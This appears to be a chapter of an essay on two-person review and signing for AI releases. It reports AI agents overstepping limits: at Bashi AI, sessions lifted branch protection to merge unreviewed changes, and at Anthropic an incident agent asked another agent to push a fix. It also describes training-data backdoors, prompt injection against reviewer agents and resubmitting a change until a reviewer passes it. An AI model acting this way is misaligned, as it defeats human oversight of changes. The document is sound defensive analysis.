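Level 4 of SLSA's Source Track is the written standard against unilateral change, and it requires two "trusted persons" to agree to each change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI agent's approval does not count towards the two. The author can be one of the two, but if the author is not a trusted person, two trusted persons must review the change. In the invented company, Tom's approval is enough for Maya's prompt edit, but an outside contractor's edit needs approval from both Tom and Maya.

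The approval must apply to the final revision. Suppose Tom approves a threshold of 0.80, and Maya then lowers it to 0.60 in the same commit that corrects a typo in the prompt. If his approval stands, the log records the new threshold as reviewed, though he never saw it. The approval should be tied to the hash of the revision, and any later edit should cancel it. This is annoying when the edit only fixes a typo, and a reviewer who must approve the same release five times will probably read the fifth version less carefully than the first. Maya can spare Tom the repeated reviews by leaving small corrections for another pull request.

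Approval also applies to only one context, such as a particular branch of a particular repository. If Tom approves a blunt, sweary prompt for a tool that only employees use, his approval doesn't allow Maya to copy it into the public assistant. Similarly, even if someone at xAI had properly reviewed the obsolete Grok instructions when they were new, that approval would have been little evidence that they were suitable for use in July 2025.

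SLSA also requires the hosting system to show reviewers clearly what the result of accepting a change would be. For an assistant that assembles its prompt from several files, the result is the whole text that the model will receive. Maya's pull request might add forty lines of old instructions to the prompt by changing one setting from "false" to "true". If the system displayed only the edited file, Tom would see one changed word. The company can avoid this by having software assemble the complete prompt before and after the change and show him both.

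The standard is weaker on what the reviewer must do with that information. Under it, reviews "should" cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. In such documents "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can meet the two-party requirement even if the reviewer barely reads the code.

It also allows a permanent exception for "trusted robots", such as a program that moves code between repositories, provided that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. This condition doesn't cover the content the robot copies. If a robot copies the system prompt every night from a document that anyone in marketing can edit, one person in marketing can change the assistant alone without tampering with the robot. The company needs the two-person rule on that document too.

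SLSA's two-party requirement doesn't specify who picks the reviewer. This is a serious omission because an author who picks the reviewer can pick an accomplice. Authors can also benefit from the choice without an accomplice. Someone in a hurry will tend to ask the colleague who approves fastest, and someone who sincerely believes in a bad idea, as the xAI employee apparently did in February, may ask a colleague who shares the belief. Software that assigns reviewers should exclude anyone who reports to the author, and the company can check its log for people who approve everything within a minute.

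### Reviewing files that nobody can read

Tom can judge the prompt edit by reading it, but to judge the new weights he has to examine what went into them and how the resulting model behaves.

| What Tom can examine | What he may find | What can still get past him |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A change in how the program selects data or scores answers | Code that looks harmless but misbehaves in rare cases |
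| Changes to the data | New suppliers, missing examples, altered answers | A few malicious documents among millions |
| The recipe: settings, stages and starting weights | An unexplained reward signal, or a starting model of unknown origin | A training run that did not follow the recipe |
| Evaluation results | Worse behaviour on the questions tested | Behaviour that appears only after a phrase nobody tested |

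The last row matters most if Maya is malicious. She could train a backdoor into the assistant, so that it answers questions about overdoses safely except when a message contains some unusual phrase. Tom could run ten thousand test questions and see excellent results because none of them contains the phrase. Evaluations are good at finding the kinds of accidental damage that somebody thought to test for. Tom gets more protection against a deliberate backdoor by controlling what goes into the training.

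So he should review the code, data and recipe before the run starts, when mistakes are easy to correct, whereas after an expensive run everyone will want to ship the result. He also needs to review the finished model. Between the two reviews, the company must verify that the approved recipe produced the file. Otherwise Maya could submit a harmless recipe and upload weights from a different run. An automated service that she does not control should run the training and record the hash of the output, which is the kind of provenance a signer relies on.

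Reviewing the data raises the question of who the author is. Maya wrote the recipe, but the model learns from documents that other people wrote, and any of them may have influenced its behaviour without opening a pull request. In late 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many documents an attacker would need (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, but they found that an attack needs a nearly constant number of documents, however large the dataset is.

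The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. If an attacker had to supply a fixed percentage of the data, they would need about 43 times as many documents for the largest dataset. If the number needed is constant, the same number of documents is enough for both, even though they make up a much smaller share of the largest dataset.

This makes spot checks much less useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and that Tom reads 1,000 documents chosen at random. In a dataset of a million documents, he has about a 10% chance of reading at least one of the poisoned ones. In a dataset of 43 million, his chance is about 0.2%. He would also have to recognise the document as malicious.

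Souly and colleagues observed the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training in which a company might teach its assistant about medicines. Their largest model was far smaller than today's leading models, so applying the result to those models is an extrapolation. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a bigger dataset dilutes the problem away.

A company should therefore treat everyone who supplies its data as an author, including website owners, contractors who write model answers, and users whose clicks feed a reward signal, as with GPT-4o. In SLSA's terms they are untrusted persons, who may propose a change but not approve one. The invented company could record each delivery of data as a proposed change, with the supplier's name, the file's hash and a list of what it adds and removes. Someone other than the employee who commissioned the data would then decide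 whether to accept it. That person could read every one of a few thousand medical answers, but for text collected from the web they can only check the sources and filters, which leaves considerable risk.

### How often reviewers find the flaw

Even when the reviewer can read everything, the protection depends on the miss rate, which the worked examples in the previous section set at 30%. Researchers have studied this rate mostly with security flaws in ordinary software. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), asked developers to find flaws that the researchers had planted at known locations in a web application called Anchor CMS. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues discuss that experiment alongside several studies of real review comments in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (2023). They conclude that developers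 can identify certain flaws, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser, but that overall effectiveness is relatively low.

Records from real projects are harder to interpret. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) analysed 267,046 review requests from 10 open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one request in 650. This confirms that reviewers catch some common flaws, but it does not give a miss rate because nobody knows how many other vulnerable changes went unnoticed. Experiments with planted flaws avoid that problem.

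*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz et al., 2021) reports an online code review experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. The code had a common and supposedly easy flaw in that it accepted input without properly checking it. Some versions were open to a textbook attack that many programmers would recognise, and others to a less familiar one. After the first review, the researchers told participants who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to look again.

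The visible textbook attack made the flaw much easier to find. According to the summary in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), a significant portion of those who had missed the flaw found it after the warning. Many participants still could not find it without seeing the textbook attack.

The warning's effect is encouraging because it means some reviewers had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. Alberto Bacchelli, one of the researchers, made the same point to PortSwigger for *The road to DevSecOps isn't always the smoothest*. *Less is More* (Braz and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 150 participants, tested whether telling reviewers to focus on security and giving them checklists would improve detection. Its summary reports that a reviewer's frame of mind affects whether they find vulnerabilities, and that suitable security guidance can trigger detection.

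A real reviewer cannot get the warning these participants got, because nobody knows in advance which release contains a fault. But the company could ask Tom a better question than "Does this look all right?" It could tell him to assume the release will harm someone who asks about an overdose, and to find out how.

These studies do not provide a miss rate for AI releases. The participants read code without a launch deadline, and the flaws were of familiar types, whereas a malicious colleague would choose an unfamiliar one. The invented company could measure its own miss rate by occasionally inserting a known fault into a pull request and making sure that nobody can deploy it. If reviewers miss 6 out of 20 faults, the best estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. The company should therefore run more trials before relying on the estimate.

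### The cost of asking someone else

Review takes time from people who could be writing changes. The 2022 summary cites earlier work that called manual review expensive and impractical, because several people may have to inspect the same code before one finds the vulnerability.

The 2019 State of DevOps survey of people who build and run software linked approval by external boards to slower delivery, but not to a lower failure rate. If that holds generally, a company that adds an approval step may delay its releases without making them safer.

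The finding concerns boards outside the team, not review by a colleague. Tom, who works on the same assistant as Maya, can open her pull request the same afternoon, run the model and ask her why she chose 0.80. A board that meets every second Thursday may see Maya's one-page summary alongside thirty other changes. Its members are independent of her, which is valuable, but they have no evidence of their own. Authors are also likely to save up changes for the meeting, and a large bundle is harder to check than a small one.

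Such a survey also cannot show that boards prevent no failures, because companies with fragile systems have more reason to set up a board. Suppose that 20% of changes at these companies would fail without a board and 15% fail with one. Companies with sturdier systems have no board, and 15% of their changes fail too. The survey would find equal failure rates, even though the boards were preventing a quarter of the failures. The same result is also consistent with boards that achieve nothing. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to follow companies before and after they introduced a board or, better, assign changes to board review at random.

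Ordinary failure rates are also a poor measure of insider threats. Most failed changes are honest mistakes, and sabotage is so rare that preventing all of it would barely change the average. A company that adopts two-party review partly to stop a malicious employee is unlikely to see that benefit in its monthly failure figures.

For the invented company, same-day review by a colleague is probably the least burdensome sensible arrangement for edits to the prompt and the threshold. New weights already need days of evaluation, so a second person's review adds proportionally less delay. Review by a board could be worth the wait for those releases, provided its members test the model themselves.

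## AI agents as authors and reviewers

Suppose Maya no longer types the new line of the system prompt herself. She describes what she wants to a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, and keep trying until it has finished. The agent opens the pull request from Maya's account. Tom's agent approves the change from Tom's account, so the repository records that Tom approved Maya's change.

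Tom may have studied the edit and told his agent to submit the approval, or he may have only glanced at the agent's summary, or been asleep. To find out whether a different party reviewed the change, the company needs to know which account approved it, which session (one run of an agent, with its own instructions) acted, which person decided, and which model judged the text. The repository records only the account. Maya's and Tom's agents may well run on the same model, and perhaps neither Maya nor Tom read the line.

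### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London start-up whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers. Manji is the technical lead of its three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a firm protects its customers' data. SOC 2 expects a firm to authorise, test and approve changes but does not require review by two people. Bashi AI chose to offer as evidence an approval from an account other than the author's.

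Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session assigned work and ran the merges, another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and the rest wrote code. They all used Manji's GitHub account, which also had permission to change the branch protection rules.

By Manji's count, agents had a part in at least 657 of the 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Of those 657, 229 carried an explicit marker. Manji inferred agent involvement in the other 428 because they came from the lead account, which agent sessions nearly always operated. Saved transcripts covered 342 of those 428 and showed that an agent session had opened 330.

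Manji then checked GitHub's records to see whether, before each merge, a second account had approved the exact revision merged and that revision had passed a test. The check excludes routine updates by a bot and does not assume that GitHub enforced the rule.

| Period | Merges | With a valid approval and test |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
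| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 |

The record for the main branch is perfect, but for 71 of those 263 merges (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried agent markers. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

Nobody can now say how many of the 71 a person considered, because Manji kept no record of who made each decision. Sometimes Manji decided and had a session pass the decision on, and at other times Manji left the decision to a session told to review adversarially. Most of the approvals went through a script that approved a change only if it had passed every automated check.

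| Question about an approval | Where Bashi AI could find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which account approved? | GitHub's record |
| Which session submitted the approval? | Transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days |
| Which model judged the code? | The same transcripts, which include the session's review |
| Which person decided? | Nowhere |

The approvals for the other 192 merges came from the engineers' accounts, and Manji's sessions had opened 185 of those pull requests. One engineer said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post. This leaves a real decision to a human, but someone who checks an agent's findings may not notice what the agent overlooked.

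Both engineers thought their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although the official run had passed. The same engineer approved two other changes on condition that somebody first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as full approvals, and the lead account merged the changes without the fix.

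### When the agent can switch off the rule

Manji's account could suspend the rule under which it approved pull requests, and agents used that power. On 25 September a session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its helper agents, and restored it after roughly two hours. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the number ten seconds later.

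From 30 September, during a security repair that the company had recorded as an emergency change, scripts lifted enforcement before each merge and restored it immediately after. Over the whole transition period, 17 merges into main or production broke the rule. Reviewers approved 13 of them after the fact and never approved the other four. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session.

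The merge script was the only check left while enforcement was off. It read a summary status instead of the required test's result, so the log recorded four merges as passing when the test had failed for three and had not started for the fourth.

On 14 October an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. They formed a stack, in which each change builds on the one below, and an engineer had approved them all. But each merge changed the pull request below it, so the agent merged six of the seven with approvals for outdated revisions and no tests of the new ones. This broke no rule, because the company's rule covered only main and production. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, still needed a fresh approval and a passing test before it could enter main. However, anyone reading the history would conclude that Manji had merged the seven pull requests by hand.

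Written instructions did not restrain the agents. In August, a helper agent merged two pull requests after Manji's team had told it to research and take no action. Bashi AI later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Of these, 35 existed only as text and three were fully backed by a technical mechanism.

Manji proposes giving each agent its own identity and reserving approval for people. Separate identities aren't enough on GitHub, because an identity that can open pull requests can also review them. The company should therefore name people as code owners, whose approval GitHub can require for particular files, and let only people change the protection settings. Someone other than the last editor should approve the final revision. Any record of a human decision should come through a channel that no agent can use, since an agent could otherwise write the record itself.

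Bashi AI had tried very few of these remedies, though they sound right. Only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist was in place during the study, and the agents were still using the lead account three days after the study ended.

The study covers one repository, three people and only two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. No auditor has examined the evidence. The study had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so agents may have submitted some of the engineers' approvals too. I would not generalise the 27% to other firms. The finding that GitHub's records look the same whoever made the decision is much safer, because it depends on how the platform works and a company about to face an audit has little reason to invent it.

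### What researchers counted in public repositories

Larger studies have to work from public records, which rarely show what a person read. Manji cites two such studies. Duma and colleagues found that most of the AI-generated pull requests they studied received no human review. Chung and Hassan classified the histories of 29,585 agent pull requests by who started and who approved them. They pointed out that a log records who executed a merge but not who decided on it.

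Raida and Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), a single developer reviewed and corrected the agent's work in 78.9% of cases. The share rises to nearly nine in ten if it includes cases where one person reviewed the work and changed nothing.

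This seems to contradict Duma and colleagues, but the samples and the meaning of "review" may differ. A developer who prompts an agent, edits a few lines of the result and merges it has overseen the work, but may not have submitted a formal review for a researcher to count.

Either way, that developer has taken the change from request to merge without another person. This may be reasonable for a hobby project, but it would not satisfy SLSA's two-person rule, under which an agent does not count as one of the two people.

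Raida and Hou also found that developers merged 81.2% of the pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those that several people had handled. The merge rate measures acceptance, and the data do not include later bug fixes or reversals, so the similar rates do not show that a second person adds nothing. The work also differed, with single reviewers mostly handling new features and groups mostly handling fixes.

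### GitHub's two rules

GitHub has one rule for people who ask its coding agent, Copilot, to write a change, and another for companies that want Copilot to approve changes. Under the first, if Maya assigns Copilot to edit the filter threshold, her approval does not count towards the required reviews, according to the GitHub documentation that Manji cites. Tom or somebody else has to approve the change. This makes sense because Maya asked for the change, so she is close to being its author.

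Since 1 September 2026, however, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval of a pull request count. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). A later edit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

| | Maya assigns Copilot to write the change | Maya writes the change and Copilot reviews it |
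|---|---|---|
| Does Maya's approval count? | No | No, she is the author |
| Who can supply the required approval? | Another person, such as Tom | Copilot, if an administrator has allowed it |
| Fewest people involved | Two | One |

The table assumes that Copilot cannot approve its own work. GitHub does not say in the announcement whether it can. If an administrator's settings allowed this, Maya could request a change and have it merged without involving another person, even though her own approval would not count.

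A company that lets Copilot approve changes to certain files no longer requires a second person to approve them. That may be fine for a spelling correction in a manual, but companies often keep system prompts in plain text files that look like documentation. An administrator who lets Copilot approve changes to every text file, intending to speed up work on the manual, might accidentally let one person rewrite an AI assistant's instructions alone.

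Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns customers that separation of duties "holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval", because GitHub can count a bot's review as an approval. It recommends giving every file a human owner, disabling bypasses, cancelling approvals after new edits, and keeping the owners' credentials away from agents. Following this advice would have prevented most of Bashi AI's problems.

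Anthropic has started to sell automated approval. In March 2026, its review agents commented on changes but left approval to the developer, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*. In November, Anthropic launched Claude Approvals in beta. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that a team writes a policy stating which changes Claude may approve and which need a person, and that Anthropic recommends most customers first run the product in an observe-only mode.

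The team keeps that policy as a file in the same repository, so anyone who can change the file can change which edits need human approval. An agent with write access could propose such a change. The invented company should require a human owner to approve changes to the policy file before it automates any other approval.

### Anthropic's account of its own practice

Anthropic's descriptions of how it reviews code are unusually detailed, but they are also marketing for the tools it uses, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, says Claude writes about 80% of merged code. Anthropic's leadership estimates that the share is above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes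 over 90% of its code*.

When someone opens a pull request, several agents review it, each with a narrow task. Clinton prefers this to one agent with a long list of duties, partly because the narrow agents "do not share biases and blindspots". Separate instructions do keep a distraction or a malicious comment in one agent's context from spreading to the others. But if all the agents run on Claude, they share its training and probably some of its mistakes.

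Anthropic sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases always need human approval. Elsewhere, agents may approve changes. The company logs their reasons, and people later examine a sample that favours the riskier approvals. New review agents start by posting comments for a person to approve, while the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Clinton does not report how many of those changes got through, so the article does not show how reliably the agents catch them.

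Auditing a sample of automated approvals is better at finding a recurring fault than a single act of sabotage. If people check 5% of approvals at random, one malicious change has a 95% chance of escaping the audit. If an agent makes the same mistake in 20 changes, the audit has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Weighting the sample by risk improves these odds only if the dangerous change looks risky. The change may also be in service before an auditor reads it.

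The team that builds Claude Code has gone further than the rest of the company. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, states the aim as the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". A revert is a change that somebody has to undo. The Japanese trade publication @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* sets out the approval tiers:

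| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few other cases | Two |

System prompts are in the middle tier, so a line like the one that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 would now need one human approval. That seems a sensible minimum. The team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, in which case the second party is a model.

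A classifier assigns each change a risk tier, and a second classifier can trigger human review even when the tier does not require it. Models therefore determine whether a person reviews a change, except when it affects files that always require human review. A malicious author's easiest plan may be to make a dangerous change look low-risk. The invented company could reduce this risk by setting a fixed tier in advance for every change to its prompts, filters and weights.

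Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes than before, and users are affected by the total number of faults. The share would also fall if agents split the same work into many small, safe changes. And since the team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, a well-hidden backdoor would not be included in the share.

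Merges across Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September, according to the company's October post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. The post describes Scion, the version-control system the company built to handle the increase. If a person needed ten minutes to read each change, 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours to read every day, and it is hard to see how any company could hire enough reviewers to do that.

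@IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* summarises what the seven engineers who built Scion said on their employer's blog. They now review the intent of each change instead of every line. All seven think Claude writes code better than they do, but they made the design decisions themselves and often had to stop Claude from breaking a core constraint or building something too elaborate.

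Anthropic also now puts more emphasis on tests that run after a merge and before deployment, because thousands of parallel changes can't queue for one branch. A change in the main branch may therefore not have passed its tests yet. Anyone relying on the tests has to confirm before deployment that the exact version being deployed passed them.

### An agent asks another agent

Clinton also describes an incident agent that went beyond the job Anthropic had given it. When an alert fires, the agent reads the production logs, finds the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts a fix. Its only permissions are to write documents, post in company channels and read the logs, so it cannot deploy anything.

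After Anthropic upgraded the underlying model, the agent used Slack to contact another Claude instance that could write code and asked it to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concludes that an agent's boundaries have to account for its access to other agents.

The agent nominally had least privilege and stayed within its permissions, but being able to post a message let it request anything that another agent would agree to do. The second agent's account would have appeared as the author, so a reader of the repository might never have learned where the request came from. The two agents also shouldn't be counted as independent parties, because the second did what the first asked.

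Anthropic fairly reports this as a success for its controls, though it does not say what the fix would have changed. The control worked because a person had to approve the fix. If a classifier had rated the fix as low-risk and let it through without human review, the request might have succeeded. A company that automates approvals should require human approval for any change that one agent has asked another to make, and should record the whole chain of requests.

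### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most code. The paper presents no new data. It argues that agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding faults, enforcing style and explaining the code to colleagues. It also claims that having people review agent-written code will not work, because the code looks plausible, the tests pass and checking properly is tedious, so reviewers approve it without really checking. The paper expects this to get worse as agents produce more code and the review queue grows.

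The third argument is that human review finds fewer faults as agents catch more of them, but costs as much as before. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working time on review.

Monperrus is surely right that an approval under time pressure offers little assurance. The engineers at Bashi AI did not claim to read every line, and experienced programmers miss even familiar flaws. But this does not show that an agent's approval is a good substitute. Much of the paper's evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix a reported fault, while a reviewer has to notice an unreported one, possibly one that the author is hiding.

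The proposal is also milder than the paper's title, because Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. A new weights file or a lower filter threshold would presumably still need a person's approval. The disagreement is therefore over how much of the remaining review to automate and who decides which changes need a person.

The main objection is that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may overlook the same faults. Monperrus concedes this and suggests using specialised models for security and requiring agreement among several agents with different models and instructions. He does not measure how much the errors overlap, which is the central question because the value of a second check depends on its independence from the first.

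Anthropic's figures provide a little evidence, though about a different pair of checkers. Clinton reports that the company looked back at old failures of claude.ai and judged that its automated reviewer, Claude, would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs responsible, all of which had escaped every check at the time. Claude would therefore have missed about two thirds of them. If it misses only 30% of bugs in general, the bugs that escaped the older checks were much harder for Claude too. If it misses 60% in general, they were only slightly harder for it than other bugs. Clinton doesn't give the general rate. The test also doesn't measure how well Claude reviews code written by Claude, because many of the bugs may have come from people.

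According to another Anthropic figure, reported by The Decoder, engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. A low rate of false alarms helps people who have to read the findings, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. A reviewer that reported one obvious bug a month and missed all the others could have the same rate.

Shared blind spots are a much bigger problem when the author of a change is malicious. Monperrus accepts that text hidden in code can manipulate the agent reading it, an attack called prompt injection that nobody has fully solved. An author with access to the same model can try different wordings in private until one works. Having five more sessions of that model review the code will then help very little, because text that manipulates one is likely to manipulate the others.

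System prompts are especially awkward for an AI agent to review because they consist of instructions to a model. The agent must judge an instruction such as "keep answers under 100 words" without obeying it. A human reviewer can be careless, but won't start following the prompt just because they have read it.

Another weakness is that an author may get a bad change approved by resubmitting it. Monperrus calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same result, but Clinton describes Anthropic's agents as non-deterministic. If Clinton is right, the same change could fail one review and pass the next. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. That is fine if the author agent fixed a real fault each time. But if a reviewer wrongly passes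 a bad change 5% of the time, and each round is independent, an author who only rewords the change has a 92% chance of getting it through within 50 rounds. The company should cap the number of rounds and send any change that reaches the cap to a person.

Requiring several agents to agree also blocks more good changes. If three agents each wrongly reject 5% of good changes, independently of one another, together they will block about 14%. Engineers may then look for ways around the check. Requiring agreement might still be worthwhile for the filter threshold, but probably not for the manual.

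The invented company could measure the overlap on its own code by collecting, say, 100 faults that its author agent left in its work and giving each to a fresh session of the same model, a model from another developer, and Tom. If the same model found 30 and the other developer's model found 60, the company would have a good reason to pay for the second supplier. It should also check whether the two models find different faults, because a reviewer that finds only 40 may be worth adding if the first reviewer missed most of them.

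A model may also be more lenient towards code that resembles its own, a bias called self-preference. To test for this, the company could plant the same fault in code written by a person, by the reviewing model and by a rival model, and compare how often the reviewer flags it.

Until it has such results, I think the company should have agents review every change, preferably using a different model from the author's, and still require Tom's approval for anything that changes the prompt, the filter or the weights. He should spend his time running the assistant rather than rereading lines that three agents have already read. He should submit the approval himself, from an account that no agent can use.

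## Signers

Tom approved a proposal consisting of a training recipe, two edited lines and a set of test results. A build service then produced the bundle of files used to answer users, and other programs compressed and copied it. The signer links the bundle to the proposal by attaching a statement that nobody can forge without the signer's key.

### How a digital signature works

A signer has two keys, which are large numbers that a program generates together. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes to everyone who needs to check signatures. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in use, signing and checking work like this:

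1. The signer's program computes the file's hash.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, a number that travels with the file.
3. Whoever receives the file computes its hash again.
4. They combine the signature with the public key and accept the file only if the result equals the hash they computed.

Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the file's hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the recipient still gets 4 from the signature and rejects the file because the two numbers differ.

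A forger would need the 7 to sign the altered file. They could work it out by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to split in a practical amount of time. (Real systems also pad the hash before signing it.) The hash function has to be strong too, because if Maya could create a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, a signature on the first would also be valid for the second.

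### What a signature says about a model

A valid signature shows only that somebody with access to the private key signed the hash. Any further assurance depends on the contents of the signed statement and the rules about who can use the key. For the invented release, the statement could name the bundle's hash, the approved revision, the service that trained the weights and the evaluations the bundle passed. Engineers call such a signed statement an attestation.

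People can use provenance to answer the question "what happened?", as SLSA (2026) puts it in an analysis of a recent attack, but somebody still has to decide whether what happened was good enough. A valid signature on Maya's bundle means that the files have not changed since they were signed and that a known service attested to certain steps. It doesn't mean that the assistant answers overdose questions safely. If Maya trained a backdoor into the weights and the evaluations missed it, the backdoored file would still get a valid signature, and a server that checks signatures would reject a copy from which someone had removed the backdoor.

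### Between "approved" and "running"

After Tom approves the hypothetical release, several others handle it, and at each step the company could end up running something he never saw.

| Step after approval | How the result can differ from what Tom approved | What the signer should check |
|---|---|---|
| A service trains the weights | The run uses other data or code | The training record names the approved recipe |
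| Testers evaluate the weights | They test an earlier version of the file | The report names the hash of this file |
| Engineers compress the weights to run more cheaply | The smaller file behaves differently | The evaluations also cover the compressed file |
| Software packages weights, prompt and threshold | It picks up a threshold of 0.60 from an old settings file | The packaged settings match the approved revision |
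| Someone copies the bundle to production | They replace a file on the way | Nothing, but the signature will no longer match |

Compression changes a model, though this is easy to overlook. It stores the model's billions of weights less precisely, which produces a new file with a new hash, so evaluations of the original file are only indirect evidence about the new one.

If Maya held the signing key, she could sign weights that nobody had reviewed, and every server would accept them. Her signature would still record that she produced the file, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone else had looked at it.

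The case against letting Tom sign is less obvious, since he is supposed to be independent of Maya. He approved the recipe before the final bundle existed, so to sign the bundle responsibly he would have to compare hashes from four or five services, which a program does faster and more reliably. Letting him sign also means that if he is dishonest, or someone steals his credentials, the company loses both its review and its check on the finished file.

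A deployer who has the signing key could replace the weights, sign the replacement and deploy it, and the signature check would pass. Checking signatures at deployment therefore protects against a dishonest deployer only if the deployer can't sign weights.

The invented company should therefore give the signing key to a small automated service that only signs. It also has to define when the service should refuse, because a signer that signs everything it receives adds no independent check.

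### Keeping the key away from the build

*Build* describes the levels of SLSA's Build Track, which exists alongside its Source Track. Level 1 requires provenance, but this is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance so that tampering after the build can be detected. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build by requiring that one run cannot influence another and that the author's build steps cannot reach the signing key.

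SLSA's *Producing artifacts* requires that the signing key be kept in a secure management system and that only the build service's own account have access to it. A build runs the author's code, so if the key is in the memory of the machine that trains Maya's weights, her training script can read it. That makes her a signer even if signing isn't part of her job.

Attackers exploited this kind of weakness on 11 May 2026 at TanStack, a project that publishes JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA's analysis, they opened a pull request, and a badly configured workflow ran its code with the repository's own privileges. The code planted files in a cache, and the release build later reused them. During that build, the planted code took a token that proved the build's identity from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages across 42 TanStack libraries. Each package had valid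 provenance naming the correct repository and workflow. The malware, a worm, went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

Several reports said that the malicious packages had valid level 3 attestations. SLSA replies that the signatures were valid but that the platform lacked the isolation level 3 requires, which would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, but the rules do prohibit both the shared cache and the exposed credential. Both runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, so a simple alert on packages from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours.

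Three weeks later, attackers got valid provenance for malicious packages at the software company Red Hat. Unit 42, a security research group, reports that they used an employee's compromised GitHub account to push malicious commits without code review and then started the publishing workflow. At least 32 packages were affected. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attackers put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches and never touched the protected main branch.

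The OWASP conference talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* suggests a practical test of whether an attacker who fully controls a build job can still produce a trusted attestation. At TanStack, the attackers could. A signer that passes this test might still have failed at Red Hat, where the attackers didn't need to break into a build because they wrote its instructions and requested the run. According to SLSA, level 3 only ensures that a well-intentioned build runs securely.

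Preventing the Red Hat attack requires linking the build to the review. The invented company's training service can run experiments from any branch, but the signer should sign for production only if the revision is on main and carries evidence of Tom's approval. SLSA recommends the same combination of source and build attestations. This still requires trusting whoever administers the build platform, since they can influence what it signs.

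### Recording each step and each combination

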